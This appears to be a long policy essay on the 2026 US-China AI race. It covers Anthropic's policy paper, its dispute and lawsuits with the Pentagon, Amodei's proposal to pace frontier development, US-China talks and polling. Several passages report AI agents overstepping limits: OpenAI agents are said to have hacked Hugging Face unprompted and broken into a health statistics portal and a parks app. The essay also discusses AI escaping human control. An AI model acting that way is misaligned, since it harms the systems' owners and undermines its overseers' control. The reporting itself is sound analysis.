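In its introduction Anthropic warns that Chinese companies could end up "even overtaking America". But in the second scenario they stay a few months behind, about where they were when Anthropic published the paper, and China gains influence because it puts AI to use faster and sells it more cheaply. This makes the scenario more believable, but it weakens the premise that the first to build the best AI sets the norms, since America still builds it first.

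In the first scenario, by contrast, a factory that sorts invoices with a cheap Chinese model has no obvious reason to switch just because the American lead has grown from seven months to two years. Anthropic's best answer is that serving customers also takes chips, so if China were short of compute, it could not run data centers for half the world. That argument holds for Huawei's cloud services but is weaker for open-weight models, which customers can run on their own chips.

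Anthropic wants Washington to close the gaps in its controls on chips, foreign data centers and chipmaking tools, to punish distillation and make it clearly illegal, and to promote exports of American AI. Each of these policies would also help Anthropic's business, though Amodei says the company lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the CCP.

Anthropic also objects to the word "race", which it says "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It prefers to describe an ongoing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. This improves on Andreessen's "We win, they lose", but Anthropic doesn't keep to it. In the same paper it calls the contest "in large part a race for compute", hopes to "lock in" a lead while a window is open, and wants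 democracies to be "winning in 2028". These statements are consistent with an ongoing contest, which can have a decisive period, but the urgency then comes from the belief that AI will soon speed up its own development, as it did for Aschenbrenner.

### Would a lead make China easier to talk to?

Anthropic gives two reasons to think that a big lead would be good for safety. When the race is close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them, and governments are afraid to pass rules. A country that is far ahead also has more influence over its rival, so Anthropic thinks safety talks with China would go best if the United States negotiated from a position of strength.

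The first reason is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the competition among American companies, which would be just as close if China disappeared. In Anthropic's good scenario, the few labs that lead the world are all American, and they would still compete to release the next model first.

The second reason is more doubtful, and Anthropic gives no example to support it. Critics of racing predict that trying to get so far ahead will instead make China less willing to cooperate. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, answers Amodei's January essay and complains that he never discusses the security dilemma. It argues that stressing hostility to China instead of cooperation creates the danger Amodei wants to avoid. From Beijing's point of view, the plan is for America to cut off China's chips, gain what Anthropic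 calls an "overwhelming AI advantage", and then open talks. A Chinese official who accepted safety limits on those terms might be agreeing to stay behind permanently.

The history of nuclear weapons mostly supports the critics. America's brief monopoly produced no agreement. Drexel thinks "clever nuclear diplomacy" later did more for America against the Soviet Union than superiority did, though he is not recommending trust. He points out that Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful atomic technology made America look responsible and drew the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries.

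Anthropic could answer that a rival with no prospect of catching up has more reason to bargain than one that expects to overtake. That may be true of trade or limits on weapons, but whoever is ahead, China has reason to cooperate on dangers that both governments share, such as a terrorist using AI to make a virus. Although Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, he names biological weapons as a possible exception, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

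### Amodei on democracies that turn on their citizens

The 2028 paper says almost nothing about how Washington might misuse AI, though Amodei had said a good deal about it four months earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He lists four tools that could help someone seize or keep total power: swarms of autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, personalized propaganda, and AI advice on strategy. He then ranks who he fears would use them. The CCP comes first, and democracies that are good at AI come second, ahead of both AI companies, including his own, and other autocracies with large data centers.

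Amodei's reason is the same one he gives for fearing the CCP. A democracy can normally stop its army and spies from turning on the public, partly because so many people would have to take part. If a handful of people can run a drone army, they don't need the cooperation of others who might refuse. Aschenbrenner left this problem open. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such weapons directly. He adds that some democracies' safeguards are "already gradually eroding".

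He proposes that democracies use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This rule is too vague to settle hard cases, since a drone army makes any country more like its enemies and he wants democracies to be able to fight. So he judges the four tools separately. He calls mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people "entirely illegitimate". He thinks autonomous weapons and strategic advice have proper uses, but asks for great caution and guardrails.

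Amodei thinks existing law would not be enough. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, but the government could probably record everything people say to one another on street corners without violating it. That used to be harmless because nobody could listen to all the recordings, but an AI could transcribe every conversation and work out who was loyal. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

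Amodei's free-society justification is more demanding than Altman's or Vance's. In his version, America's claim to lead depends on what it does with AI, and he names particular things it must not do. When he published the essay, his company had been arguing with the Pentagon since the previous autumn about two of his four tools, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contracts had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The fullest account of what followed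 is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and memos from both sides.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier could have a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he threatened to either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei soon pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the department could not do without it.

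In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 to drop restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, giving a different reason for each. He called domestic mass surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" even where it was legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anybody's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current AI too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be essential to national defense, and said he had offered to help make them reliable.

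The Pentagon and Anthropic were mostly arguing about who gets to decide how the military uses AI. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and wanted only to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on preventing those uses (Fortune, 2026).

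The government had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and an army can't plan around a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. AFPI said a company may decline the government's business but should not expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, added practical worries in a memo. He said that Anthropic's leaders wanted the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception, and that one executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports, that operation was the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

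Anthropic denied ever objecting to a particular operation. Its better reply is that a limit to "lawful" uses restricts the government less than it seems to, because the executive branch is usually the first to interpret the laws that limit it, and often does so in secret. "All lawful uses" also permits any use of AI that Congress has not yet considered.

The case is difficult because the government did more than switch suppliers after Anthropic refused to sell. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and OpenAI announced a deal of its own within hours of the break. But Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and said its position was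 "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". On March 3 he formally designated Claude a supply chain risk. The next day Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that it did not apply to Anthropic. Once the Pentagon has installed Claude on its own systems, the company can't see the questions people ask, change the model or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostile manner in the press.

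Judge Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had not given it a hearing first. She noted that agencies were by then working with Anthropic on Mythos, which would be unusual if they suspected the company of sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

A month later the Washington court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called that order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal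 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic would do this to keep Claude from tasks the department considered necessary.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority did "not doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". In response to the point about installed models, the majority said that Anthropic trains each new version and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. On free speech, the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

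Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage, and that a company that openly states its terms engages in neither. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws and different orders. The majority's account of the motive explains why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense, or why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude. Judge Lin's explanation of those measures is more convincing, particularly since Michael's own memo listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the things that raised the risk.

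The Washington designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

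The case gives defenders of American leadership some support. Anthropic publicly defied the military, sued it, and won in one court. It is very hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs on Anthropic's side from 149 former judges, retired service secretaries, the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. The case also contains no evidence that the Pentagon has used AI for mass surveillance of Americans. But a judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against a critic, and the safeguard in dispute was only a contract clause, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing and the Pentagon could escape by changing suppliers.

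### Limits, values and nationalism

Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's White House on AI, holds that the free-society justification requires limits at home. This follows because anyone who wants America to lead on the grounds that it doesn't use AI to control its citizens has a reason to make sure it never does. A company's terms of service are a poor way to ensure that, and so is a White House policy that the next president can cancel. The arguments that the Pentagon and Amodei make against each other both support having Congress set those limits. The Pentagon says elected officials should decide, which includes members of Congress, and Amodei says the law has not caught up, which Congress can change.

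Agreement on limits would still not settle how American values are supposed to get into AI. In June, Drexel described three models of how this happens that American leaders use, usually without saying which one they mean.

- Breakaway dominance: whoever gets far enough ahead in technology spreads its values along with its power, as Britain did after its industrial revolution.
- Encoded values: designers build values into the technology, and countries compete to spread their own version.
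- Emergent control regimes: rivals gradually work out shared rules, as America and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons.

Each model implies a different policy. Under the first, America should go as fast as it can, and its values will follow. Under the second, it has to decide what democratic AI would be like, build it, and sell it at a price poor countries can afford. Under the third, it should look for agreements that suit its interests and propose them before China does.

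Drexel thinks Washington focuses far too much on the first. He doubts that either country will get far enough ahead, partly because he believes researchers are losing faith in a sudden takeoff. That reason is weak, since expert forecasts have been moving toward earlier dates. His better reason is that Chinese labs keep following within months and at a fraction of the price. He also thinks America has no positive idea of what its AI is for. China tells its developers which values to build in, while American statements of principle are often "window dressing". American deepfakes and political targeting may already do democracy more harm than good. He proposes a presidential council or congressional commission on democratic AI, modeled on George W. Bush's council on bioethics.

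Anthropic's 2028 paper uses all three models but puts the lead first, followed by exports and talks with China from a position of strength. If Drexel is right that the lead is unlikely, exports and talks will have to start without it.

A council would also have to deal with a disagreement that Drexel doesn't discuss. Amodei refused the Pentagon in the name of democratic values, by which he meant the liberty of citizens against their government. Hegseth called the refusal incompatible with American principles, meaning the authority of an elected commander over the armed forces. Both are American values, and a model can't be trained to give them equal weight when they conflict.

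Current Affairs rejects the whole project. It grants Amodei's worst fears about AI for the sake of argument and concludes that handing such power to rival nations is the real danger. Its main objection is to the word "autocratic", because repression is something a government does to its own people, and Amodei admits that the Chinese would suffer most from it. The magazine argues that other countries should care whether a government is aggressive, and it thinks America's record of aggression is far worse than China's, citing Vietnam, the wars after 2001, the capture of Maduro and the threats to take Greenland. It compares the entente of democracies that Amodei proposed in 2024 to the alliances that turned a local crisis into the First World War. It wants the United Nations to regulate AI.

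The distinction between repression and aggression is sound, and few people who make race appeals observe it. The magazine compares the two countries much less carefully. It calls China "a far more rational and trustworthy actor" without mentioning China's threats against Taiwan or its hacking of other countries' infrastructure, and a country's restraint while it is weaker is little evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage. The same caution applies to America. Anyone who thinks the magazine is half right, and trusts neither government with that advantage, has a reason to oppose an American monopoly as well as a Chinese one.

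Anthropic's two red lines don't resolve this objection, because one of them protects only Americans. The company supports using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence, and its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. Nothing in the contract would stop the United States from using Claude to watch a citizen of Brazil or Germany.

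## September to December 2026: the race with China as a reason to slow down or not

In May 2026 Anthropic wanted America to widen its lead over China to a year or two. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using part of that lead for "pacing", which means slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can catch up. Amodei still appealed to the race, citing the danger of China as a reason to limit how far American companies should slow down. Members of the Trump administration cited the same danger as a reason not to slow down at all.

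### Amodei's plan

On September 8, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" within the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was "correct". According to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

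Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

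He thought that calls in 2023 for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so studying their safety was like learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave, which gives researchers something to study, and Amodei believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He may be right, but the time is only useful if researchers know how to use it, and by Hubinger's account they had no complete plan.

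Amodei proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
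3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

The second step fills a gap in Anthropic's May paper, which contained little about the pressure that American companies put on one another. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, publicly agreed with Amodei. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies also signed a statement calling for the tools needed to pace automated AI development. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), the companies still had no common definition of a slower pace, the science of verifying compliance was young, and the government would have to remove legal barriers and stop any company from defecting.

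### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei attached a condition about China. As Bauschard (2026) summarizes it in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of projects associated with the CCP. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

If America's lead is six to nine months, toward the upper end of the 2026 estimates, and its companies work at two thirds of full speed for a year, they will make eight months' worth of progress and lose four months of the lead. America would still lead by two to five months at the end of the year if China's pace didn't change.

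America loses less of its lead by slowing down if Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, because they then slow down too. Suppose half of China's progress comes from copying and slows in step with America's. In a year when America makes eight months' worth of progress, China makes six by itself and four by copying, so America loses only two months of its lead.

| Share of China's progress that comes from copying | Lead lost in a year | Left of a six-month lead | Left of a nine-month lead |
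|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| A quarter | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Half | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Three quarters | 1 month | 5 months | 8 months |

The condition also limits the total delay. If China copies nothing, a lead of six to nine months allows a delay of the same length, which is less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. If half of China's progress comes from copying, the same lead allows a delay of 12 to 18 months. Either delay would use up America's whole lead.

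Two writers on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), argue that the size of today's gap matters less than what the gap would be if America slowed down. They distinguish China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from America through distillation, espionage, smuggled chips and the use of American models in research. Some of these sources, such as smuggled chips, would not slow down along with American companies. Chinese developers could also keep learning from American models already on sale, so their slowdown would start later than America's. The lower rows of the table are therefore optimistic.

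But tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation partly because they think America can do something about it. If distillation accounted for half of China's progress and America stopped it, China would make six months' worth of progress in a year while America, still at two thirds speed, made eight, so the American lead would grow by two months even during a slowdown. Nobody knows the real share, and some copying would surely continue. Still, someone who cares mainly about the lead may have more to gain from preventing copying than from keeping American companies at full speed.

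In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) gives a different argument that America can slow down without falling behind China. Parrack assumes that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and thinks this matters more than a few months' lead in research. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack roughly estimates that this would make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. If the American lab slowed to two thirds of that speed, it would still be about a quarter faster than the Chinese one.

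If American research were almost twice as fast, as this estimate implies, Chinese models should have fallen further and further behind since 2023, and they haven't. Copying may have made up the difference. If so, Parrack's argument works only if American labs become much harder to copy and steal from. Parrack wants them to use the time for that, and warns that a lead is illusory if a rival can steal it overnight. Parrack also considers the objection that China could pool its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

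Parrack's point about using AI is stronger. Pacing in this sense limits the compute that goes into research and leaves companies free to run the models they already have. Suppose American companies have nine units of compute and China has one, half of which it puts into research. If the American companies together put the same amount into research, they would have 8.5 units left for running models, 17 times China's 0.5. Even if three American labs each matched China's research, the ratio would be 15 to one. Much of that compute could go into defending against Chinese cyberattacks.

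Racing can also waste time. Parrack points out that accidents, pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and that the company had notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of those delays. They show that working at full speed saves less time than it seems to, but not that a company working at two thirds speed would end up ahead.

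### Bessent, Trump and Brose

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helps to run both AI policy and economic relations with China. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked this above safety and job losses. In September he went further at an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart, saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter".

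Taken literally, this makes a Chinese lead as bad as human extinction. Whether America should slow down depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 7 percent but raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10 percent to 20 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, America should keep going. If the catastrophe is four times as bad, it should slow down. Bessent gave no reason to think them equal. People might one day escape Chinese dominance, but they could not recover from extinction, so he would also have to argue that a Chinese victory would be both terrible and permanent.

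President Trump replied to Amodei the next day from his golf resort in Ireland. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he wanted America to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers "that won't happen". Trump didn't say what the winner would win, so his remark supports racing only for listeners who already believe that the prize is enormous and that slowing down would forfeit it. Anyone who believes AI could be that powerful also has some reason to take its dangers seriously.

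The leaders of the House of Representatives were closer to each other than Trump and Amodei were. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted "some guardrails", but not if they meant losing America's edge over China, which he called a national security threat. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted "decisive action" to slow development. Neither explained what Congress should do. Johnson's position is compatible with Amodei's condition, which also rules out falling behind.

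Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, says AI improves so fast that a country that falls behind can never catch up, an argument Bessent and Trump had left out. His company makes autonomous weapons and therefore has a stake in an arms race. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), the Washington Post column that quotes him, contrasts this with the Cold War, when America could always have closed a missile gap by building more missiles. By this reasoning, a Chinese lead in AI would keep growing because better AI helps build better AI.

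This is the old permanence claim, and it still requires progress to keep accelerating. But Amodei could hardly dismiss it, because he had just said that AI was speeding up its own development. Brose takes self-improving AI to mean that America can't risk losing its lead, whereas Amodei takes it to mean that AI may soon improve faster than anyone can understand or control it.

If Brose is right, America may also lose more by delaying than the table suggests, because a month's head start matters more when progress is accelerating. That is a reason to keep any slowdown clearly shorter than the lead, but not to rule one out, because a country that slows a little and stays ahead still has the growing advantage Brose describes. He also said that America must be "as careful about it as humanly possible". Some care, such as better security, takes only money, but some requires slowing down, as when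 a company waits two months for a test result before going on.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that Amodei's plan threatens both ways to win the race: reaching superintelligence first, and making the open-weight models that the rest of the world builds on. Leavy thinks China is already ahead on the second. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Amodei wants companies to be able to withdraw dangerous models, which is impossible once others have downloaded them.

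Leavy has found a real conflict, because the White House's 2025 plan encouraged American open-weight models as a way of gaining influence, and a strict rule about withdrawal would exclude the most capable ones. But China gained its lead in downloads while American companies were racing, so they evidently did not fall behind for lack of speed. They could also slow down at the frontier while giving away older models that testers have found safe.

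### Lead in what?

Stefan Bauschard agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never defines the lead his argument depends on. A country can be ahead in hacking, robots, factories, energy or the number of people who use AI, and no country has to be ahead in all of them. Amodei warns that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies, but that would take factories as well as models.

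The objection is strongest against Amodei's condition, because a company can't slow down by exactly the length of its lead without knowing how long that lead is. Estimates made in 2026 ranged from about four months to nine, so a company could pick the low figure to justify releasing its next model, or the high one if it wanted competitors to slow down. To decide how much to slow down, it would make sense to measure the abilities that make a lead dangerous, such as hacking and automated AI research, rather than scores on school mathematics.

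Bauschard's point about factories may support Amodei's argument. China's larger manufacturing base could let it turn an advantage in AI into drones faster than the United States could. A six-month Chinese lead might then be more dangerous than an American lead of the same length, though neither would be decisive by itself.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. Amodei does not assume this in the passage that Bauschard quotes. He says that Chinese projects will run the risk of losing control, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies, so a Chinese lead would be bad in either case. But he still needs to show that American companies would be much less likely to lose control of the same technology, and the Hugging Face attack makes this harder.

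Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in their October paper on the "triple risk" of racing that a race makes both war and the loss of control over AI more likely, whichever country is ahead. Bauschard also fears war, citing a warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or American AI companies if it thought the companies were close to AGI.

Rendall and his co-authors doubted that whoever was ahead would be willing to stop, and events that autumn only partly supported them. OpenAI did pause training and scrap a release over safety concerns, and Amodei offered to slow his company somewhat. But Trump, whose cooperation they needed for any binding agreement, treated the idea as handing victory to China.

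They do not fully answer Bessent. A slower America makes an American accident less likely, but if it let a less careful China take the lead, the accident could happen there instead. Amodei's condition is designed to prevent that. For someone who accepts that both losing control of AI and a Chinese lead are dangerous, slowing down only as far as America's lead allows is easier to defend than racing or stopping.

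### Who decides the pace at home

In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), was winning the competition among AI companies. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but did not want the industry to police itself. The leading company also has a selfish reason to like a common speed limit, because it stays ahead if every company slows down by a third. That is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the limit, though it doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

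At the end of September Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump had dismissed the warnings but soon endorsed some of the precautions. But a voluntary accord is weak protection against the problem Amodei described, because a company that expects to fall behind can leave it.

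In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to ask for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI largely without people), and pacing. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and was voluntarily taking first steps toward the rest. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

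The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was frustrated that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without arguing for it. The assertion matters for the policy because a delay of several months may be enough if careful work can make superintelligence safe. If nobody knows how to make it safe, as Hubinger's reply to Coxon suggested, the American lead over China may run out before anyone learns how, and Amodei's condition would then require American companies to speed up again.

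Anthropic also has to explain why it keeps building the technology it warns about. It has always answered that if careful companies leave the frontier, careless ones and authoritarian states will take their place. This argument has some merit, but it could justify almost any speed as long as a rival is close behind. Amodei's condition is better because it requires the company to say how much of its lead it would give up. To test whether he means it, outsiders would need a stated estimate of the lead and evidence that Anthropic had slowed down accordingly. The evaluators he has invited in could help provide both.

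In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause, saying it was irresponsible to let companies build more advanced AI if their own leaders admitted they were losing control of it.

Amodei's condition rules out such a pause unless China accepts one too, because it would stop American companies however small their lead was. Supporters reply that if superintelligence would escape the control of anyone who built it, America would gain nothing by building it first, and an American pause would at least stop the country closest to building it. This argument depends on near certainty that control would fail. If a careful developer has a reasonable chance of keeping control, or if China could use AI well short of superintelligence to dominate others, an American pause would give up something valuable. An agreement with Beijing would matter a great deal in all these cases.

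### What Washington and Beijing agreed

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping said little in public about AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the American trade representative said they had not discussed chip exports, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had joined the trip. The Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI, while Bessent described a narrower "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other nonstate groups.

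*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) urges both governments to keep the talks small and technical. Experts would exchange ways of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, without bargaining over chips or limits on development. A meeting in Geneva in 2024 had gone badly because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats and political officials. Neither side has to trust the other in such an exchange, since each adopts whatever it finds useful. But a country worried about falling behind will not slow down just because it has learned a better test.

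Bessent argued in June that China was willing to talk only "because we are ahead", and Anthropic had reasoned similarly in its May paper. The talks are some evidence for this view, but China may also want to talk because the technology threatens it, whoever owns it. MacCarthy and Schonander date the renewed interest in talks to April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos could find unknown flaws in software.

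Chinese officials reacted with hostility to Amodei's September plan. The foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the commerce ministry treated it as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei had given them grounds for suspicion by repeating, in the essay proposing the plan, Anthropic's requests for tighter controls on chips, chipmaking tools and foreign data centers. From Beijing's perspective, American companies would slow down by no more than their lead while the American government held China back.

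The distrust extended beyond officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes code that AI will soon write as well as he does. Liu says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same models if he held back. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and thinks it should be cheap and openly available to everyone. Much like Anthropic, he reasons that the technology is dangerous, that somebody else will build it anyway, and that the wrong people must not have it to themselves.

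Yet less than two weeks after Beijing dismissed Amodei, the two governments reached an agreement on AI when Xi came to Washington. According to the White House account reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), they would hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Bessent, who had said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, had worked on the channel in the talks before the summit.

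Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the same two results and also puts the next round in November. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese state news agency still called it artificial intelligence. Neither account mentions slowing down. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

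The incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on nothing else. Parrack lists cases where OpenAI's agents got into an Australian health statistics portal and a state government's parks app. If American agents broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, Chinese officials might well mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick, honest explanation could prevent retaliation. But as Berkowitz points out, nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, and a government embarrassed by its companies' mistakes might prefer to say nothing.

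The agreement did not persuade Trump to support Amodei's third step. Within days he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei praised the hotline in November but repeated that America should maintain its export controls while seeking coordination.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal on pacing that keeps it permanently in second place, and that America should use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. The threat works only if America would withdraw it once China agreed. Amodei insists on keeping the chip controls whatever happens, which would take away the most obvious thing America has to offer.

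In principle, his condition and China's are compatible. He would let American companies slow down enough to give up their whole lead, which would leave the two countries level, so China would no longer be in second place. But Anthropic called for a lead of 12 to 24 months in its May paper, and a Chinese negotiator who has read it will want to know whether America is offering parity or trying to keep that lead.

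## The 2026 midterm campaign: whether the appeals persuade voters

When Americans elected a new Congress on November 3, 2026, officials and executives had been warning them about China's AI for nine years. Polls suggest that most Americans want their country to lead in AI. Far fewer want it to lead if that means weakening safety rules, and many don't want to live near the data centers that leading would require.

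### Whether it matters that America leads

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults, conducted June 22 to 28, on how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. According to Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22 percent said extremely important, 21 percent very, 34 percent somewhat, and 22 percent not too or not at all. Since 77 percent consider it at least somewhat important but only 43 percent consider it very or extremely important, advocates of racing and their critics can each cite an accurate figure in their favor.

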